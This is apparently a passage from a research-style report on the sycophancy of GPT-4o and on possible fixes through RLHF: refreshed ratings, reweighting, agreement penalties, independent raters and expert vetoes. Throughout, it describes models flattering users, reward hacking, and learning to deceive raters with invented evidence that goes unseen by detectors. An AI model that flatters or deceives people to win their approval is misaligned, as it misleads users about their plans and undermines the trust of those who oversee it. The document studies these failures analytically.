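None of these measurements shows what users would say if they knew how the model arrived at its praise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest, about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. Many apparently mistook the support for an impartial opinion. In the experiment that varied the source, people who considered the adviser more objective were also more influenced by its sycophancy.

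This supports the exploitation reading, but it doesn't show how much of the approval came from users being misled. A user can call a reply fair and still like it mostly because it took her side.

Cheng and colleagues could have run the missing test in their live chat experiment. After participants gave their ratings, the researchers told them that the model's opinion had been assigned in advance. Asking for the ratings again would have shown how many people withdrew their approval. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they leave this for future work.

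Knowing that an AI wrote a sycophantic answer apparently doesn't protect people from its influence. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted the same reply less and rated its quality lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but its sycophancy influenced their judgment just as much. The study didn't test a more specific warning that the model would have supported almost anyone.

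### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

People who kept using GPT-4o after its sycophancy became widely known provide a different kind of evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026, users protested again. Fortune (2026) quotes one who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

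These users come closer to endorsing the model on reflection than anyone in an A/B test, because they had used GPT-4o for a long time, could compare it with its successor, and had probably heard the criticism. Their attachment is evidence that some people still approve of the model when they know its reputation, which the faithful-optimization reading requires. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who depend on a chatbot may be poor judges of whether it is good for them, and people can know that a model flatters its users and still believe what it tells them about themselves.

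There were also few protesters. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o every day by February 2026, which Fortune estimates could be about 100,000 people. The protesters were a self-selected part of that group, so the protests can't show what the average user wanted. The low figure also doesn't show that everyone else disliked GPT-4o, since most people probably use ChatGPT's default model.

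The protesters missed GPT-4o as it was before and after the April update, not the update itself (HH), which OpenAI had withdrawn after a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries regard the restored version as sycophantic too, but users may have valued its warmth or familiarity more than its agreement. OpenAI said that when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took into account that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

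OpenAI's internal response suggests that the dissatisfaction extended beyond the protesters. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If people were returning less because GPT-5 validated them less, this would be evidence from a much larger group than the protesters that validation brings users back. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and Turley also said that OpenAI was facing more competitive pressure than ever before.

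## Whether fresh ratings from users would have corrected the model

The simplest way to update a reward model is to retrain it on new ratings of the same kind, collected on newer answers. In April this would have helped mainly if users rated flattering answers lower than the reward model predicted. OpenAI had some evidence on that before launch from an A/B test that recorded how users reacted to HH.

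### How a refresh works

Researchers call the procedure iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out a typical round:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these choices, with or without the choices from earlier rounds.
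4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the new reward model, and the resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

With thumbs data, users would rate single answers instead of pairs.

Fresh ratings cover the answers the policy writes now, which may differ from those the reward model learned from. If extravagant praise scored well only because the old data contained hardly any of it, thumbs-down ratings for such praise would lower its score.

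Developers can collect fresh ratings every few months or almost continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), compares three schedules. In offline training, all the ratings concern the starting model's answers. In periodic training, the developer retrains the reward model and the language model from scratch after each large block of ratings (25,600 choices in the paper's experiments). In online training, both models change slightly after every 64 choices. OpenAI may already have used a slow periodic schedule, with each update to GPT-4o trained on ratings of the previous version, but it hasn't said so.

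### Experiments on refreshing

The benefit of fresh ratings has been clear since the early research on learning from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games by learning a reward from comparisons of short video clips. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons collected at the start, the reward predictor for Pong sometimes captured only part of the game's true reward, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies went on endlessly.

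In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games the agents found loopholes, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued during training, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common.

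However, continued feedback didn't correct the raters' own habit of approving of something other than the intended outcome. Human raters produced clearly worse results than simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters also penalized the character's death, which the game's score doesn't do.

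Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of fresh ratings on a small language model with 410 million parameters. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. Each of four rounds added choices on 1,000 instructions. Without fresh ratings, the language model's score from the simulated raters eventually turned negative as training moved the model further from its starting point. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the model had moved far from that point. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

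The researchers got the best results by keeping the ratings from every round and restarting the policy each time from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. When they continued from the latest policy, it didn't recover after overoptimizing a second time, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. If this holds for larger models, OpenAI should have added ratings of HH to its older data and retrained from an earlier version, because training the flattery out of HH could have been difficult.

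Asghari and colleagues report a much larger benefit. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched offline training on 200,000. Fresh ratings alone don't account for this, because the method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and asks about the most informative pairs of responses. The same simulated rater supplied the choices and judged the final models, so the experiment measures how efficiently a model learns to win approval. If raters liked flattery, an efficient method would need fewer ratings to learn to flatter them.

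Meta has run a similar loop with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each deployment, the team gathered recent conversations and new annotations, then retrained its reward models and the chatbot. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, and the best raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. This is good evidence that retraining on fresh data can keep improving a chosen measure in a real product. But the measure was engagement, so a flattering character that people talked to for longer would have counted as an improvement.

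Some methods update the reward model without new human ratings. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, proposes adjusting it during training on the current policy's answers. This may keep the scores more consistent as the policy changes, but it can't reveal that users find a new kind of praise irritating, because no user has rated that praise.

### What one refresh would do to flattery

The earlier example with invented numbers can show what a refresh would change. The old version's answers earned a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and the reward model predicted 85% for the new version's. To simplify, suppose every candid answer has the old rate and every flattering answer the new one. The reward is the log-odds of a thumbs-up, and the model flatters in 30% of its answers before reinforcement learning. OpenAI collects fresh ratings, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy from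 the same starting point, at the tilt strength of 4 used before:

| Thumbs-up rate for flattering answers | Reward gap in favour of flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (predicted, no refresh) | +0.89 | 94% |
| 66% (fresh ratings) | −0.18 | 17% |
| 78% (fresh ratings) | +0.42 | 70% |
| 84% (fresh ratings) | +0.81 | 92% |

If the reward model had misjudged approval and the real approval rate was 66%, one refresh would turn the reward against flattery, and the model would end up flattering less than it did at the start. If the real rate was 78%, the refresh would remove about half of the reward gap, but training would still more than double flattery.

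At 84%, fresh ratings would change almost nothing. If the approval was sincere, that is the correct result for a reward meant to predict thumbs-up, and more rounds of ratings wouldn't change it.

The 84% could also come from users misled by the praise. Suppose they would give only 70% if they knew how weak their plans were. A reward based on that informed approval would have no gap, and flattery would stay at 30% instead of rising to 92%. OpenAI wouldn't see the problem in its ratings, because the retrained reward model would predict them almost perfectly.

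A refresh could even make deception worse by training the reward model to score convincing flattery higher. Suppose half of the flattering answers crudely call every plan genius and get a thumbs-up 78% of the time, while the other half cite plausible but invented evidence of demand and get one 90% of the time. The old reward model predicted 85% for both, so a chatbot trained with it would produce equal amounts of each, about 47% of all answers. After the refresh, the convincing kind would make up 96% of answers and the crude kind 2%. The refresh would look like a success because the overall thumbs-up rate would rise from about 83% to 89%.

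This example assumes that the starting model already writes both kinds of flattery and that training is strong. The danger is still realistic, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to deceive simulated users even though it received fresh feedback in every round.

### What the A/B test implies

OpenAI's A/B test did much of the first half of a refresh by collecting users' ratings of HH's answers, and the results favoured HH. If OpenAI had retrained the reward model with those ratings added to its data, the reward model would probably have scored HH's answers above the old version's on average. Another round of training would then have pushed the model in roughly the same direction. The test is the best available evidence that a refresh before launch would not have fixed the problem.

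But a favourable average doesn't prove that retraining on fresh ratings would have rewarded flattery. An A/B test summarises the ratings in a few totals, whereas a reward model learns from each rated answer. Suppose 80% of ratings come from practical tasks, where approval rises from 70% to 75%, and 20% come from personal conversations, where flattery lowers approval from 70% to 60%. Overall approval rises to 72%, so the new model does better in the test. A reward model trained on the same ratings could learn to give flattery lower scores in personal conversations.

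The reward model could also attribute good ratings to the wrong feature of an answer. If HH wrote better code and opened its answers with praise, users would give those answers a thumbs-up for the code, but the reward model might attribute the ratings to the praise, much as Meta's heart model attributed hearts to goodbyes.

Part of the solution is choosing carefully which answers users compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mainly compare the current policy with a trusted reference policy. They use raters' choices to learn a correction to the existing reward, which mostly lowers the scores of behaviour that raters rejected. In simulated control tasks, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For GPT-4o, it would mean having users compare HH's answers with those of an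 older version, while keeping most of the existing reward.

Such comparisons would still mix the effect of praise with the other differences between the two versions. Wolf and colleagues draw both answers in each pair from the same policy, which makes it easier to separate praise from skill. If HH wrote two equally good answers about a business plan, one effusive and one restrained, the users' choice would mostly reflect the praise. This would work only if HH wrote enough restrained answers. OpenAI hasn't said whether its side-by-side test compared answers from one version or from different versions.

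Meta's live test of hearts also shows the risk of relying on averages, because the version that repeated its goodbyes received the most hearts. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes by reading conversations. With fresh ratings, the heart model might have learned to predict few hearts for unnecessary goodbyes, but the ratings would probably have confirmed that users liked the bubbly tone.

### Whether a larger or longer test would have caught it

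A wider test might not have changed the result. If OpenAI chose its testers at random, their average reaction should match that of all users, apart from sampling error. More testers would make the average more precise but wouldn't turn a clear preference for HH into a dislike of it.

A larger test would help more with detecting harm to a minority of users. In the earlier invented test, each version had 500,000 users and 5,000 ratings. A group that made up 1% of users would supply about 50 ratings per version, so the difference in its approval between versions would have a margin of error of about 18 points. A test 100 times larger would reduce the margin to about 2 points, but it would expose a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users to each version. Even the larger test would reveal the harm only if someone analyzed that group separately and its members disliked the flattery. If vulnerable users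 enjoyed it, their ratings would make the new version look better.

The full release was a much wider test, and the feedback turned negative, although OpenAI hasn't said which signals changed. Retraining on thumbs ratings would have reduced the reward for flattery if those ratings fell sharply over that weekend, but would have kept rewarding it if they held up while complaints multiplied on social media. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests lacked "the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail, which suggests that more ratings of the same kind might not have corrected the model.

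Ratings from that weekend could also have corrected some of the approval given by users who had been misled, since some users had by then seen screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd ideas. But this correction would have depended on a public scandal, and it might not have extended to subtler flattery that nobody had yet mocked.

A longer test could have shown whether people tired of HH or left. Meta's seven-day tests allow some time for this, and Han and colleagues looked at who was still using the chatbot in the second week. Both periods are too short to show that a business failed a year after the chatbot praised it.

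OpenAI also announced an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could comment on a model before launch. These volunteers would probably resemble the vocal users who complained in April, so they might well have caught HH's flattery. They would have done so mainly by describing what they disliked, which a thumbs-down doesn't record.

### Retraining compared with the rollback

Once HH was public, retraining could hardly have been faster than the rollback, which took about 24 hours. At Meta, Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 AI chips for one iteration of reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI would also have needed time to collect ratings, retrain the reward model and check the result. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's would have brought the total to more than a week, and without a rollback users would have kept getting HH during that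 time.

In practice, both companies updated their models much less often. OpenAI made five major updates in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. Meta released eight versions of its character model over roughly nine months, or about one every five weeks.

An online loop could react sooner, but it would be risky to run on a live chatbot. Asghari and colleagues found that models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse, and that a small adjustment to the training signal prevented the decline. If a model changed after every 64 choices, nobody could test each version before users received it. In April, the staff who tried HH by hand came closest to identifying the problem, and continuous updating would have left little room for their judgment.

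One advantage of retraining over a rollback is that it can produce a new version rather than restore an existing one. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If users' ratings penalized flattery, OpenAI could have restored GG as an emergency measure and then retrained to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding without the flattery. But if the ratings favoured flattery, the new model could have been as bad as HH.

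### When critics stop rating

The effect of repeatedly collecting new ratings also depends on who keeps giving them. If people who dislike flattery leave, the remaining raters will approve of it more on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Suppose 60% of raters like flattery and give a thumbs-up to 85% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. The other 40% dislike flattery and give a thumbs-up to 45% of flattering answers and 75% of candid ones. Overall, candid answers lead by 72% to 69%. If half of the raters who dislike flattery stop rating, flattering answers lead by 75% to 71%. A reward model retrained on the remaining raters' feedback would start to favour flattery, which could drive away more of the raters who dislike it before the next round.

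There is some evidence that dissatisfied users leave. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of thumbs-down on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. They controlled for first-day usage, but the result is a correlation and isn't specific to flattery.

Taken at face value, it implies a smaller shift than the one in the example. The critics in the example give flattering answers a thumbs-down 40 percentage points more often than the other raters do, which corresponds to about 25% lower odds of staying. If half of the other raters stayed, about 43% of the critics would. Candid answers would still lead after one round, but by 1.3 points instead of 3. New users would slow the drift further if they had the same mix of tastes as the original group.

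Critics can also drop out of the ratings without leaving ChatGPT. Those who start using it only for practical tasks would no longer rate the conversations in which flattery is most common. Some users, by contrast, missed GPT-4o's warmth after GPT-5 replaced it. If they left or rated less often, later ratings would have made flattery look less popular than it was.

OpenAI could limit this drift by asking the same panel of users, including those who had stopped using ChatGPT, to rate every version. It could also rely more on paid raters. Nie and colleagues made trained annotators' choices their main reward because data from ordinary users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Paid annotators are less likely to leave because a chatbot annoys them, but they also have less reason to enjoy praise for a business plan that isn't theirs.

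## Whether a different reward would have corrected the model

Replacing users with paid annotators changes whose approval the reward measures. OpenAI could also have changed when it asked for ratings, what it asked people to judge, or how much each signal counted toward the total reward. These changes matter most if users sincerely liked the flattery, because asking them the same question again would have produced the same answer.

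### Giving user feedback less weight

The simplest repair is to restore the primary reward signal's earlier share of the total weight. In the first cereal cafe example, the candid answer scores higher as long as the primary signal has more than 62.5% of the weight. This repair could work under either reading because it reduces the influence of the thumbs score, whether that score mispredicted approval or measured it correctly.

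Reducing the weight of the thumbs signal only works if the primary signal clearly favours candour. In another of the earlier examples, the primary signal scored candid answers just 0.02 higher, while the thumbs signal scored flattering ones 0.3 higher. The primary signal would then need almost 94% of the weight for candid answers to score higher overall, and the thumbs data could contribute little even where they are useful, such as in flagging broken code. OpenAI could preserve more of their usefulness by reducing the weight only in conversations about personal plans and decisions. It could also use only thumbs-down ratings, though users may give those to candid answers they didn't want to hear.

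Restoring the old weights would also restore any faults in the old reward. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences for some time. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Training on users' choices may explain why the March version, GG, was already sycophantic. OpenAI hasn't said whether the comparisons were part of its primary signal. If they were, giving that signal more weight would have replaced one measure of approval with another.

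The same report contains some evidence for the faithful reading. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than OpenAI expected on the website LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Visitors were rating new answers, so the training had produced real approval as well as a high predicted score. However, this version came before the April update, and Wen and colleagues found that training on preferences from the same website can make wrong answers more convincing.

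OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues at the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. It gave no figures for how heavily it weighted that feedback before or after the change.

### A penalty for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a more targeted repair, which subtracts something from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues start with the policy that ordinary training would produce. They then look for the policy closest to it, in KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the model did before reinforcement learning. Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy, and that a developer can reach it by training on a corrected reward:

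$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda^{*}(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{t}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the tilt strength, and each $m$ is again the average of $e^{t\hat r}$ within one group of answers. If training would already reduce agreement, the penalty is zero.

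In the reward-gap example, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every candid one. The ratio $m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{correct}}$ is therefore $e^{0.5t}$, its logarithm is $0.5t$, and dividing by $t$ gives a penalty of 0.5 at any tilt strength. At a strength of 4, different penalties would have these effects:

| Penalty | Remaining gap in favour of agreement | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
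| 0 | +0.5 | 76% |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 5% |

When scores vary within each group, the average gap can be a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.7 lower on average, but a few scored very high, so strong training still increased agreement. At a tilt strength of 2, the formula gives a penalty of 0.86, while a developer who checked only the averages would have concluded that no penalty was needed.

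The penalty doesn't depend on why the reward favoured agreement, so it can correct a preference that came from users as well as one that came from errors in the reward model. But it only prevents reinforcement learning from adding sycophancy. If 30% of the starting model's answers endorsed false beliefs, 30% of the trained model's answers still would. Yang and colleagues found that open models had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, and this penalty wouldn't remove that part.

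Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement can still vary widely between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts concern business plans, where the gap is 0.9, and half concern facts, where it is 0.1. At a tilt strength of 4, a shared penalty of about 0.64 would keep average agreement at 30%, but the model would agree 55% of the time about business plans and 5% of the time about facts.

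Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to tell sycophantic answers from others, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked an open language model to comment on 300 poems under three conditions: the user gave no opinion, liked the poem, or disliked it. They generated up to 32 comments for each request and selected the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged which comments were most positive. When they selected by the original reward, the comments depended more on the user's opinion as the number of candidates grew. With the penalty, they depended on it less.

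This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse a reward's bias toward sycophancy, at least for comments on poems. But selecting from 32 comments is a much weaker test than reinforcement learning, which can push a model toward answers that it rarely wrote before and that the probe scores wrongly. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Shapira and colleagues, who didn't test their own penalty, warn that training against any agreement detector may exploit its errors, particularly when an answer supports the user through selective framing without openly agreeing.

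An imperfect detector could even make sycophancy worse while appearing to reduce it. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are agreeing and 70% are candid, and the detector catches four in five of the agreeing ones. It would then catch agreement in 24% of all answers and miss it in 6%. With a reward gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 and a tilt strength of 4, the agreement it catches would fall to 17%, but the agreement it misses would rise to 32%, bringing actual agreement to 49%. The penalty would have led to the kind of exploitation that the first reading describes.

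### Raters who didn't write the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the people rating the answers also wrote the prompts, as ChatGPT's users do. People tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and the author of a prompt usually holds the belief it expresses, while another rater might not.

If users chose agreement with their own business plans 62% of the time and independent raters chose it 52% of the time, training on the raters' choices instead would shrink the reward gap from about 0.5 to 0.08. At a tilt strength of 4, agreement after training would drop from 76% to 37%. Most of the amplification would disappear even though the raters still slightly preferred agreement.

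If the faithful reading is right, this change addresses the main cause of the sycophancy by relying on raters who have no plan for the model to praise. It offers less protection against deception. The paid judges in Wen and colleagues' study hadn't written the questions they were checking, and they still accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training. Independent raters may also know too little about the user to tell whether praise is deserved.

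The conjecture is plausible but untested. Shapira and colleagues themselves describe another cause of the bias: raters may prefer a supportive answer even when they don't share the user's belief. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised quality ratings less when participants discussed their own conflicts in live chats than when they imagined themselves in a stranger's. If the conjecture were right, we would expect the opposite, but this is weak evidence because the live chats differed in other ways. OpenAI could test the conjecture by showing the same pairs of answers to the users who wrote the prompts and to other people.

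Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports using feedback from written rules or other AI models, which needn't reproduce human raters' biases. But a broader standard may not be enough, since the preference model Sharma and colleagues tested didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers.

### Satisfaction over time

In its first post about the update, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily but did not define the term. A reward based on return visits, an obvious measure, would probably have favoured HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw, because HH reportedly also increased daily return. It would also have given high scores for some of the worst-off users, since the heaviest users in the study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tended to have the worst outcomes.

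OpenAI could instead ask users, months later, whether the model's advice had helped. Someone who had praised an answer about her cafe might judge it differently after the cafe closed. This would correct some approval based on a mistaken belief, and some that was sincere at the time but that the user later regretted.

Delayed feedback would miss users who never recognize the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated kept believing them, even though the consequences included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written gave lower ratings, so delayed feedback would probably detect that kind of harm better. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they may have missed users who later stopped believing.

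Delayed satisfaction is also hard to use as a training reward. Over three months a user may have hundreds of conversations, and a single rating at the end doesn't show which of them helped. OpenAI was updating GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so the ratings could arrive after it had replaced the model. A reward model could estimate later satisfaction from an answer, but training could then exploit its errors.

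The measure is more practical for comparing whole versions. Suppose a flattering version would reduce the share of users satisfied after three months from 70% to 68%. About 8,000 survey responses per version would usually be enough to detect the difference, and collecting that many is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI would need to include people who had stopped using ChatGPT and keep both versions running for the full three months.

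### Expert judgment

The expert testers who had doubts about HH could rate answers to train a reward model. But experts can rate far fewer answers than users can, and a policy trained to score well on a reward model of their judgment could exploit its errors too. Letting experts block a release avoids the second problem, because their verdict isn't used as a reward.

OpenAI chose the second approach. In its post of 2 May, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH's launch whether users' approval was mispredicted, won by misleading them, or sincere.

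But experts have preferences and blind spots too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that Model Behavior, the team that objected to HH, had helped turn ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Its members may therefore have accepted a lot of warmth before they objected. GG had also reached users in March, presumably after similar testing.

Engineers also can't learn from a veto how to fix the reward. If OpenAI had heeded the testers' doubts about HH, it would have kept the old version and would still have had to decide what to train the next one on.

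### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5

Few people expected a complete fix. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought nobody could yet fully solve such problems because they were a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored each of the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The approach resembles the agreement penalty, although OpenAI hasn't published a formula or said whether a person or a model assigned the scores.

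OpenAI reported large improvements for both the ordinary model, gpt-5-main, and the version that reasons before answering, gpt-5-thinking:

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts | Change in live use compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and based them on random samples of responses from early A/B tests. The figures are useful because they come from real conversations, whereas fixed prompts may leave out the situations in which the model most often flatters users.

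OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the April update (HH), so the figures don't show how much GPT-5 improved on that update. OpenAI also didn't publish results for a GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score, so other changes to the model may have contributed. If OpenAI tested GPT-5 with the same scoring method it had used in training, the model may partly have learned to be sycophantic in ways that method misses.

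User preferences still had a role in GPT-5. A router decides which GPT-5 model answers each request, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users prefer a response and measured correctness. The correctness signal may limit any pull toward flattery.

Tests by two outside groups support the view that GPT-5 was safer in some of the conversations where validation is most dangerous, though neither group measured everyday flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognize harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

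In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported in an addendum to the system card that responses falling short of its standards had decreased by 65–80%. The experts supplied a standard that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers, which is the remedy that follows from the faithful reading. But the update covered conversations with people in distress, so the result doesn't show whether the model still overpraised business plans.

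### What a successful correction would show

GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores don't show why GPT-4o became sycophantic. Penalizing flattery can reduce it whether the reward model had overrated it or users had approved of it. If the penalty had failed, that wouldn't have shown the cause either, because the penalty might have been too small or the flattery detector unreliable.

The penalty's effect on users' ratings would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI trained two models, identical except for the penalty, and it reduced the share of flattering answers from 94% to 30%. Suppose also that candid answers earn a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and that the reward model predicts 85% for flattering ones. If users actually give flattering answers a thumbs-up 84% of the time, the penalty would lower overall approval from 83% to 74%. If the real figure is 66%, the penalty would raise overall approval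 from 66% to 69%. A fall would mean that users had approved of the flattery, and a rise would mean that the reward model had been wrong. Neither result would show whether users' approval was sincere or came from being misled.

The closest real-world evidence is the complaints about GPT-5's coldness, which led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as Schechner and colleagues report. The complaints fit the view that OpenAI lost some sincere approval by making the model less validating, although it had also changed the model's style, for instance by cutting back on emojis.

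### Coldness and commercial pressure

A correction can also go too far, because a detector trained on examples in which warmth and agreement occur together may penalize both, and may penalize agreement even when the user is right. Suppose the starting model agrees with a correct statement 90% of the time and the reward favours agreement by 0.5. At a tilt strength of 4, a mistaken penalty of 1.0 for agreeing would reduce agreement to 55%, so the model would seem less sycophantic but give worse answers.

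If users dislike the corrected model, the company has a commercial reason to weaken the correction. OpenAI declared a "code orange" in the spring of 2025 to put more resources into the sycophancy problem. In October it declared another, over growth, in Turley's message that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. That month, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to relax some of its restrictions. It also let users choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly".

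In December Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported. In his memo, he asked staff to improve the model through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on the model told them that training on user signals had increased daily use by a "wow" amount.

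The memo's wording also fits a safer approach, since better use of feedback could mean filtering it more carefully. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming too agreeable. Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the earlier method.

These reports show that OpenAI's leaders were again judging ChatGPT partly by measures on which GPT-4o had done well. They don't show that GPT-5 became more sycophantic. But a company under that pressure could undo much of a correction with a small adjustment. In the agreement-penalty example, halving the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise agreement from 30% to 54%.
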